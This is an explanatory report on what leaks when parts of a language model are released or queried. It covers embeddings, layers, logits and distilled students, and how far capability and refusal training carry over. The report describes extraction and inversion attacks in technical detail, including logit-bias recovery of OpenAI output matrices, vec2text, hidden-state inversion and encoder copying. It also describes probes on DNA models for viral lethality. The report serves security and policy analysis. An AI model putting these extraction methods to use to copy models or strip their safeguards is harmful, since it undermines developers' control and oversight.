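# Partial model releases and distilled students: how much dangerous capability and safety behaviour carries over

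## What can leave a developer's hands short of the full weights?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Current models have billions of them. Anyone who has all the weights can run and change the model without its developer. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers.

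A developer might also release less than the full weights. It could publish one table of weights or a few layers, show outsiders some of the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, or publish a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers. Publishing some of a model's parts or signals while withholding the rest is called a partial release. Outsiders can obtain some of this material without the developer's agreement, since anyone allowed to query a model can save its outputs.

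### From a sentence to its next word

Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a numeric label from a fixed vocabulary. The first set of weights, the embedding matrix, is a lookup table that turns each label into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Mistral 7B, a small model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A developer could publish this table alone. It holds one vector per token regardless of context, so "capital" gets the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about a bank loan.

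The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral 7B. A layer adds to the vector that it receives. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step, for one position in the text, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at "is" comes to reflect "capital" and "France". The feed-forward update transforms each position's vector separately. The vector after any layer is a hidden representation of the text so far. Two different things could leave the developer's hands at this point: the representation, which is one result for one text, or the weights of the layer, which produce such results for any text.

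After the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters for the next word. The model multiplies it by an output embedding matrix and so obtains one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Many models reuse the input table here, a practice that *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes as the more common one. Publishing either table of such a model publishes both. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

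p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over all tokens j

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 6 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 2 for "the", the probabilities would be 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

A person using a chat window sees only text. A programmer using an application programming interface (API) may also see output probabilities. Typical APIs return at most 20 of these, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), though a provider could return anything from none to the full set of logits. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. Companies usually hide the full trace from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from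 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Pieces of a model can be more useful in combination than separately. The model's hidden representation is a vector with the same number of entries at every layer, so someone who has the output matrix can apply it to a representation from a middle layer and get a provisional prediction. Researchers call this the logit lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses it only on a model's last ten layers because the readings are unreliable at early ones.

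### What each route gives, and what it leaves to do

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines distillation in its glossary as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Often the student starts as a base model, which has already learned from a large amount of text, and is then fine-tuned on the teacher's answers.

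| What leaves | What the holder can do at once | What the holder must still train or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Look up and compare vectors for single tokens; use the table to start a new model | Every layer, and so everything that combines tokens into the meaning of a sentence |
| Hidden representations of given texts | Compare texts; train a small classifier on the vectors | The layers that produced the vectors and those that follow; new texts need the owner's help |
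| Weights of some layers | Run and fine-tune those layers; use the whole model if the owner runs the rest | The missing layers |
| Logits or output probabilities | See how likely each alternative was; collect a detailed training signal | Nearly all the weights, although some facts about the last step follow by calculation |
| Text outputs, with or without reasoning traces | Use the answers; save them as training data | A complete student, which takes a base model, computing power and enough answers |
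| A distilled student, released in full | Run it, fine-tune it and pass it on | Nothing in order to run it; only whatever ability the teacher has and the student lacks |

The routes differ in how much control the owner keeps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. The argument concerns full weights, but it also applies to an embedding matrix, a set of layers or a student, since these are files too. The owner computes representations, logits and text afresh for each request, so it can stop providing them at any time, although it cannot retrieve what people have already saved.

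Releasing only some of a model's layers is the least familiar route, and anyone who wants the full model must still train replacements for the missing ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, consider a customer who runs most of a model on local machines while secure hardware conceals a few layers. Their attacker knows the design of the concealed layers but not their weights. The attacker replaces them with randomly initialized layers of the same design, then trains the assembled model on answers from the original. Huang and colleagues measure the result by the distillation ratio, which is the copy's benchmark score divided by the original's. If the original answers 70% of questions correctly and the copy 56%, the ratio is 0.8.

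### General ability, dangerous capability and safety behaviour

A ratio like that measures general ability, which is how well a model performs ordinary tasks. It doesn't measure dangerous capability or safety behaviour. Dangerous capability is ability that would materially help someone to cause severe harm, for example with chemical, biological or cyber weapons. Safety behaviour is what a model has been trained to do to avoid harm, above all refusing harmful requests. General and dangerous ability overlap, since skill at writing software also helps in attacking it. But a model's levels of the two can differ, for example if its developer removes texts about pathogens from the training data and leaves the rest of biology in.

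Safety behaviour can be separated from both because developers mostly add it later. In pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires broad knowledge. The resulting base model continues text and has had no particular training to decline a request for a poison. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and reward the outputs that people prefer, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them.

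One strong version of this division of labour is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure this by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights, including any extra data or weights in the program. For models of 3 to 32 billion weights, programs of as little as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction-following. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-weight model at ordinary precision fill about 14 gigabytes. Post-training still made a large difference, because it made existing abilities much easier to reach. With only pretrained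 weights, the best scores could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and after post-training the same scores took programs several orders of magnitude smaller.

None of those tasks involved refusing. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied both knowledge and refusal. To locate knowledge, they gave a model a false statement ("The city of Seattle is in France"), replaced one hidden representation with its counterpart from a true statement about Paris, and checked whether the model's output changed from false to true. They repeated this for every layer and position to map where the facts affect the output. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. For refusal, they looked for a direction in the space of hidden representations that separates harmful from harmless requests.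 The post-trained model's direction worked when they applied it to the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect on the post-trained one. Post-training therefore left facts where pretraining had stored them, but added much of the mechanism for refusal. The models were small and the facts simple, so the exact figures may not generalize.

Post-training can change a model's ability as well as its manner. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces some effects of post-training to weights in the early layers, where it changed how a model's question drew on the text provided and affected the quality of the judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A student that learns from a post-trained teacher may therefore gain abilities that were not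 easily accessible in any base model. Whether it also learns to refuse depends partly on what the teacher's answers contain, and a collection of solved mathematics problems contains hardly any refusals.

Providers often run filters, separate from the model's weights, that screen requests and answers for harmful content. These filters act only on what passes through the provider's own service, so they don't cover layers or a distilled student run elsewhere.

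### Open, closed and the levels between

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, though public argument often considers only open and closed weights. The levels are: fully closed, staged release, access through a hosted application, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the model in four sizes over nine months. A leak can also move a model from one level to another. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

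Later papers have kept the gradient but differ on how to use it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that how far up the gradient a model may go should depend on the safety its developer has demonstrated. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that availability is not enough, because people also need the means to use what is available. They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B takes at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips. But one of the small students that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 runs on a personal computer. A student may therefore reach far more people than its more capable teacher.

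Solaiman's levels rank ways of accessing a whole model, and none covers the release of only some of its weights. The closest thing to a scale for partial releases comes from research on AI audits. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to everything, with many levels of grey-box access in between. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access to logits, input embeddings and hidden representations as grey-box.

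The research case for partial release is that evaluators can learn more with access to a model's probabilities and hidden representations than from its text alone. An evaluator who sees only text must sample repeatedly to learn how often a model would give a dangerous answer, while probabilities allow a direct estimate. Access to hidden representations also supports attacks that expose weaknesses questioning alone misses.

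Privacy is another reason to release only part of a model. Hospitals may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, and their suppliers may be unwilling to hand over a whole model. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes split inference, in which the customer's machine runs the first few layers and sends only hidden representations to the server. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a design that keeps both embedding matrices and the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B with the user, and runs the other 28 layers in the cloud. Mistral 7B is already public, but using the same design for a secret model would give every customer both embedding matrices and an eighth of the layers.

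Recipients of part of a model might use it to reconstruct the whole. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a general rule for auditors that, resources aside, stronger access brings its holder closer to reproducing the system. Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, catalogues the techniques, from recovering weights to training a student on answers from an API. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that such a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a developer can release a closed model's full weights later but cannot take them back once released. The same holds for any part that people have downloaded, so a mistaken release would be permanent.

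*Offsite-Tuning* (2023) describes a way for a customer to customize a model without receiving its full weights. The owner sends the customer a small trainable piece of the model, called the adapter, and a compressed imitation of the rest. The customer fine-tunes the adapter on private data and sends it back, and the owner fits it into the real model. The imitation has to resemble the original closely enough to steer the training in the right direction, but not so closely that the customer no longer needs the owner.

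## What does someone gain from a model's embeddings alone?

The word "embedding" can refer to three things, which differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who obtains them. The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or document. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell text embeddings through APIs, often for search, because texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. An encoder, the network that computes text embeddings, has an embedding matrix and a full stack of layers. A developer that publishes an encoder is therefore publishing a complete model, though it outputs vectors rather than sentences.

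### The embedding matrix

Meta's Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers. Its embedding matrix therefore has

128,256 × 8,192 = 1,050,673,152 weights

which is about 1.5% of the model's 70 billion. The model has a separate output matrix of the same size, which adds another 1.5%. Small models devote far more of their weights to the matrix. Doubling the vector length doubles the matrix but roughly quadruples the weights in each layer, and larger models usually have more layers too. Einarsson (2026), in *Beyond IceBERT*, trained Icelandic encoders of several sizes with one vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. The matrix makes up about 68% of the weights in the smallest, which has 12 million, and 6% in the largest, which has a billion.

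The embedding matrix can't reason or write, even when it contains most of the model's parameters. It gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same vectors in a different order, and the model's layers are needed to work out who bit whom. Someone with only the matrix can see that the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" are close together, but can learn little else.

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested how much a model's layers depend on a meaningful embedding matrix. He replaced the learned vectors with ones computed from images of each token's characters, and kept them fixed throughout training. A model with half a billion weights learned almost exactly as fast as an otherwise identical model with an ordinary matrix. Neither model showed any knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Bochkov reports scores of 22.3 for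 the model with fixed vectors and 11.4 for the other, and guessing among the four options scores 25. The learning curves are better evidence, and they suggest that layers can learn to build meaning from vectors that contain none.

A learned embedding matrix can still help a new model. Kim, Balasubramanian and Kang (2024), in *On Initializing Transformers with Pre-trained Embeddings*, trained small models from scratch, starting some with a random matrix and others with one from a finished model. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A random start gave 60.9% accuracy, and the matrix from Google's BERT gave 66.3%. Shuffling the BERT matrix, which kept its numbers but destroyed their arrangement, lowered accuracy to 61.0%, so BERT's training had evidently put something useful into that arrangement. The matrix of another Google model, T5,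 lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.6%. Its numbers were much larger than a new model handles well, and rescaling them only brought accuracy back to the level of a random start.

For language models, *GUIDE* (2025) starts a student of 400 million weights from parts of a teacher and then trains it. With the teacher's embedding matrix alone, the student closed 23% of the gap with the teacher in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Adding one of the teacher's layers brought this to 27%, and adding eight brought it to 22%. This is a useful saving for someone who already planned to train a model, but it doesn't help someone who can't afford to train one. However, in *Extracting General-use Transformers for Low-resource Languages via Knowledge Distillation* (2025), copying a multilingual teacher's embedding matrix into a student meant to learn one language made the student worse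 at recognizing names.

The head start from embeddings also seems to shrink as models grow. Einarsson started some encoders with both the layers and the embedding matrix of Ettin, a family of English encoders, adapting the matrix to the Icelandic vocabulary. Others got Ettin's layers with a random matrix, and others started from scratch. When Icelandic text was scarcest, the layers alone supplied 50% of the gain in question answering at 12 million weights, 74% at 25 million and 93% at 59 million, so the matrix's share fell from half to under a tenth. The exact shares are uncertain because Einarsson had only one layers-only run at each size.

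Engineers also use one model's matrix to give another model a new vocabulary. In Goddard and Neto's *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025), the receiving model was Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion weights, and the new vocabulary came from Llama 3. The two models share a little over half of their tokens. For each token t that Mistral lacked, the method looked for at most 64 shared tokens j whose Llama vectors add up to roughly the Llama vector of t:

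Llama(t) ≈ Σ a(j) × Llama(j)

It then built the missing vector from Mistral's own vectors with the same coefficients:

Mistral(t) = Σ a(j) × Mistral(j)

Without any further training, Mistral's MMLU score fell from 64.5% to 62.2%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. Goddard and Neto attribute the larger drop to how the models split numbers, since Llama 3 uses groups of up to three digits and Mistral uses single digits. When they transplanted Mistral's vocabulary into a Qwen model that also uses single digits, the GSM8K score fell by only 5.6%. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used the same method to put a Portuguese vocabulary into three Qwen models, which removed about 68% of their embedding weights and preserved much of their benchmark performance.

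The ability in these transplants comes from the receiving model. Mistral still scored 58.5% on MMLU when Goddard and Neto filled in every missing vector with zeros, so Llama's matrix contributed at most a few points. Someone who obtained a secret model's matrix would get about as little from it, just a map of how its tokens relate to each other. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) reports that researchers who recovered output matrices through an API saw no immediate practical use for them.

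### What vectors reveal about a text

An attack called vec2text turns text embeddings back into text, which many organizations that store embeddings in databases assume nobody can do. The attacker needs only the vector and the ability to query the same embedding service. One network turns the vector into a first guess at the text. The attacker sends this guess to the service, and a second network uses the difference between the returned vector and the original vector to correct the guess. The attacker can repeat the correction several times.

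Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained this attack against current commercial services and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack reproduced 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions word for word. With Mistral's service, it reproduced 18.5% and 31.6%. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain part of the higher health figures, which Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying to clinical notes. They did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers correctly.

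Hidden representations can reveal much longer texts, because a model computes one for every token instead of one for the whole document. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3 with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of the original tokens recovered. None of the four practical defences they tried fully prevented the attack. A hospital that uses split inference and keeps the first few layers on site therefore doesn't ensure that its records stay private.

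Some systems therefore distort the vectors before sending them, by adding noise, mixing tokens together or secretly reordering the vocabulary. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) trains an attack on distorted vectors of known texts and on the victim's distorted vectors, whose texts the attacker doesn't know. Against one recent defence, it recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. In a medical example, it got the patient's age, sex and antidepressant right but the pulse and blood pressure wrong. Defences held up better when the server only had to classify whole sentences. For tasks that depend on individual words, text could still be recovered under any distortion weak enough to keep the vectors useful.

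This is a serious privacy problem, but it gives the attacker no new ability. For example, someone who reconstructs a medical prompt gets a patient's history, which a doctor or the patient wrote, but becomes no better at diagnosis.

### Copying an encoder

A model's ability carries over when someone collects its vectors for texts they already have and trains their own encoder to reproduce them. Tamber and colleagues did this to the best embedding models that OpenAI and Cohere sold in 2024. They started from BERT large, an open model with 340 million weights, and trained it on about 8.7 million web passages and search queries to produce vectors that point in the same direction as the originals. The vectors cost $68 from Cohere or $88 from OpenAI, and training took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor, which cost about $198.

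The table shows search quality, scored from 0 to 100, when the copy processes both the queries and the documents. The last column is the distillation ratio.

| Service and test | Original | Copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, web search | 71.1 | 71.8 | 1.01 |
| Cohere, average of 17 other search tasks | 52.8 | 47.1 | 0.89 |
| Cohere, biomedical questions (one of the 17) | 45.7 | 34.9 | 0.76 |
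| OpenAI, web search | 71.7 | 68.8 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI, average of 17 other search tasks | 52.5 | 46.7 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI, biomedical questions (one of the 17) | 41.0 | 28.4 | 0.69 |

The copies did best on the kind of text they had trained on, and lost a quarter or more of the score on biomedical questions. A copier interested in biomedicine would presumably send biomedical texts instead. Copying with fewer pairs also works better if the two models are related. With 100,000 pairs and the smaller BERT base, a copy of Cohere's model reached 67.5 on web search, while a copy of OpenAI's reached only 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its model on a version of BERT, because the tokenizer it published is BERT's. They advise companies to start from a model that outsiders can't guess.

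Image encoders are no harder to copy. *StolenEncoder* (2022) copied a commercial encoder from Clarifai with 5,000 queries, for $16. It also copied OpenAI's CLIP, using a set of images less than 0.03% the size of CLIP's pretraining data.

These ratios overstate how much ability came from the vectors themselves, because BERT had already learned a great deal about language before it was trained on them. Tamber and colleagues also cite an encoder that another team built on BERT base. It scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tasks, against 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. A competent team could thus reach the same level without copying either model, so the copier mainly gained a cheaper and quicker way to get there.

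A developer might also publish a model's encoder and keep the rest private, but the encoder could help outsiders copy the rest. *Gecko* (2026) describes such a design for image classification. Attackers queried the classifier and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. Those who reused the exact public encoder had no consistent advantage over those who didn't. But the second group started from a public network of the same design with standard pretrained weights, which is nearly the same as having the encoder. The result is therefore little evidence about an encoder that has no public equivalent.

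### Encoders that support dangerous predictions

Copying a model's ability to rank search results is harmless, but some open biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, produce representations that could help predict how dangerous a virus is. Refusal training offers no protection here because these models output vectors and probabilities, not replies to requests. Some developers have instead left viral sequences out of the training data.

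A common way to test what a representation contains is a linear probe. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, takes its vector h for each sequence, and fits

prediction = w · h + b

to examples with known answers. Only the list of numbers w and the single number b are learned, so the probe itself has little room to work anything out. If it predicts well on new examples, the information was probably present in h in a simple form.

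Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, applied such probes to the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, a DNA model. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, from its training data. One probe was trained on 37 published measurements of how lethal influenza A strains are to mice. Its predictions for the other 332 had a correlation of up to 0.46 with the measured values, which accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation between strains.

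As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 77% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.26. Llama therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation without that training, perhaps because related strains have similar sequences and similar effects. Both figures come from each model's best layer, which inflates them. Evo 2's advantage is still notable, because its developers had tried to keep this subject out of the model.

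A second test concerned mutations in viruses that infect people, and how much each one changes a measured property such as growth. Ranking the mutations by Evo 2's own probabilities gave a correlation with experiments of about 0.03. A probe trained on 5,600 mutations reached 0.159 on some 148,500 others, about the same as the probability scores of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. An evaluator who looked only at Evo 2's outputs would have missed this. The comparison between the probe and Evo 2's probabilities isn't quite even, because only the probe had labelled examples to learn from. Llama's best probe, with the same examples, reached about 0.10, so Evo 2's own contribution was roughly 0.05. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and do not think they amount to a real-world threat.

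Llama is a lenient control for a DNA model. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) uses stricter controls on an easier task, distinguishing viral proteins from human cellular proteins. Probes on the ESM family of protein models separated the two almost perfectly. They beat classifiers that used only protein length, amino acid composition or pairs of neighbouring amino acids, as well as one that used how well the model predicted the sequence. At a threshold that wrongly flags one in a thousand cellular proteins, the probe identified 6.2% of viral proteins with the smallest ESM-2 model and 55.4% with the largest. Recognizing viral proteins is at least as useful for screening as for misuse, so this is evidence of how much information the representations contain, not of how dangerous they are.

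Unlike those two studies, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models that differ only in their training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Their probe used the models' attention weights, which record how strongly each position in a sequence draws on each other position, to predict which positions far apart in the sequence touch once the protein has folded. Without viral training data, precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion. All proteins fold under the same physics, which may be why the models could learn most of this from other organisms. Removing viral data did more harm to predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins,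 which Maiwald and colleagues made from the largest model's own probabilities. The correlation between those predictions and experimental results fell by 0.124.

Someone with the encoder's weights can apply such a probe to any new sequence, while someone with only a published file of vectors can apply it only to the sequences in that file. Customers of an embedding service can fit the same kind of probe to the vectors it returns, for as long as the provider accepts their sequences. They could also try to copy the encoder, as Tamber and colleagues did with search models. The results for search models don't show whether a copy of a biological encoder would keep the faint signals that these probes pick up, but the losses on biomedical questions suggest that this would depend heavily on which sequences the customer sent.

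## What can be worked out from a model's output probabilities?

A language model's last step multiplies a hidden vector by the output embedding matrix. Outsiders who see enough of the resulting probabilities can work out how many numbers the hidden vectors contain and recover the matrix, except for one ambiguity that no output can resolve. Researchers did both to commercial models in 2024. Earlier layers are much harder to recover.

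### Five tokens and two dimensions

For example, if a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and hidden vectors of two numbers, its output matrix W has five rows of two numbers each. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the token's row by the prompt's hidden vector h, entry by entry, and adding the results.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 2) | Prompt C, h = (3, 1) |
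|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| runs | (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 | −1 |

An outsider sees neither W nor the hidden vectors, but can work out from the logits that column C equals five times column A minus twice column B. For "Paris", 5 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 7, and the same rule works for the other four tokens. The logits for any further prompt will also be some combination of A and B, because every hidden vector is a combination of (1, 1) and (1, 2). The rank is the number of columns needed to build all the others. Here it is two, which is the hidden dimension.

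Recovering W is harder, because other matrices fit the same data. The outsider could take columns A and B themselves as the matrix, so that the row for "Paris" is (3, 4), and give the three prompts the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −2). All fifteen logits come out right. In general, for any invertible matrix G,

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so a model with the output matrix WG, whose earlier layers produce G⁻¹h, has exactly the same outputs as the original. In the example G has four entries. In a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 it has about 16.8 million, and the outsider knows none of them. The ambiguity disappears if the developer has published every layer except the last, since anyone can then compute h and solve for W.

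The ambiguity is a little smaller for modern models, because they rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last multiplication. The possible vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which the matrix turns into an ellipsoid. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains how fitting this ellipsoid to the logits reduces the unknown G to a rotation, and recovers a toy model's matrix almost perfectly up to that rotation. A rotation preserves the distances between token vectors, so the outsider would learn which tokens the model places close together. The rotation stays unknown because an opposite rotation of the hidden vectors would cancel it, leaving every logit unchanged.

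Even without W, the outsider can calculate missing logits. Suppose a fourth prompt gives logits of 4 for "Paris" and 2 for "Lyon". If the outsider uses columns A and B as the matrix, the unknown vector (a, b) must satisfy 3a + 4b = 4 and 2a + 3b = 2, so a = 4 and b = −2. The other three logits are then 0, 2 and −2.

Commercial APIs return probabilities, usually as logarithms, instead of logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

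log p(i) = z(i) − log Σ exp(z(j))

where the last term is the same for every token. Subtracting the average log-probability from each one removes that term. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, prove that probabilities are therefore confined to a space of the same small dimension as the logits.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

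Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the method on open models, where they could check the answer. Because computers round numbers, the logits never fit a smaller space exactly. The team therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how far a set of vectors spreads in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the spread drops sharply to almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough. The method came within one of the correct dimension for five of the six models tested. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model's hidden vectors occupy only 757 dimensions.

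No commercial API that the team knew of returned full logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to the logit of a chosen token. Customers use this to encourage or block particular words. An attacker can use it to push any token into the top five. If R is the token that was most likely to begin with, and the attacker adds a bias B to token i, the logits differ by

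z(i) − z(R) = log p′(i) − log p′(R) − B

where p′ are the probabilities after the bias. After prompt A in the example, "dog" has a logit of 0 and "Paris" has 3. A bias of 10 makes "dog" the top token, and its log-probability exceeds that of "Paris" by 7. Subtracting the 10 gives −3, the true difference. Each query can cover four new tokens alongside R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for one prompt. Finding the hidden dimension is cheaper than recovering the matrix, since it only requires somewhat more tokens than there are dimensions.

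With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied this to five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

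OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. For Ada and Babbage, the team recovered the whole matrix, up to the unknown G, and found a typical error of less than 0.0007 per weight when they compared it with the real one. To protect the weights, the team did not extract the other three matrices. OpenAI had already retired Ada and Babbage before the paper appeared, so the attack matters mainly as the first precise recovery of any weights from a commercial language model.

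Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a version of GPT-3.5-turbo in February 2024. OpenAI's API gave varying answers to identical queries, apparently because several slightly different copies of the model were running. The team could tell which copy had answered from the difference between the two highest log-probabilities, and so could sort the answers by copy. The spread dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th dimensions, but they put the model's width at 4,096 because developers tend to choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the count. They guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights per token, like most known models of that width.

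The figure of 4,096 is less certain than the measurement behind it. It is correct only if about 500 of the 6,000 outputs were faulty. OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two, since Babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536. The measured range also includes 4,608, which is 36 × 128.

### How the APIs changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One measure the team had suggested was to let customers use logit bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in the same query.

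That makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Customers who can set a bias but see only the chosen token can raise the bias on one token until the model picks it. The bias needed shows how far that token's logit was behind the top one. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency, but pointed out that someone could pay for the full attack once and publish the result. Anyone else could then work out a new prompt's missing logits from about as many known ones as the model has hidden dimensions, as in the example with "Paris" and "Lyon".

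Removing logit bias altogether would stop the attack, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around this defence. But customers would lose a useful way to control the model's wording. Letting them list forbidden tokens instead would preserve some of that control. Providers can also disguise the hidden dimension by adding spare columns to the output matrix and multiplying them by random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024. Adding noise to the logits protects the matrix better than it protects the hidden dimension. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimated hidden dimension was still correct at the highest noise level tested.

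Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should be cautious about blocking access, because the space that a model's outputs occupy also works as a signature. They showed that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. A customer could therefore detect that a provider had replaced a model without announcing it. If the logits for a prompt changed but the space did not, the likely cause would be a new hidden prompt or fine-tuning that left the last layer unchanged. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model under its own name, although slight fine-tuning would hide this.

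### Does the last layer help with copying the rest?

An embedding matrix is of little use by itself, but the recovered one lets an attacker turn each set of logits back into a hidden vector, up to the same unknown G. The attacker can then get a final-layer representation of any prompt they submit, though each new prompt takes another query.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that the matrix could still strengthen other attacks. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) describes a modest example, a test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The test uses only information that this kind of attack could steal. It is a privacy risk, but it does not copy any of the model's ability.

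More worryingly, a stolen last layer could make it easier to build a working copy of the whole model. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, tried this on distilGPT-2, an open model with six layers and 81 million weights. They estimated its output matrix from fewer than 10,000 queries and used that estimate as the fixed last layer of a student model. They then trained the student's other layers to match the target's output probabilities on public Wikipedia text. The procedure took less than 24 hours on a graphics processor.

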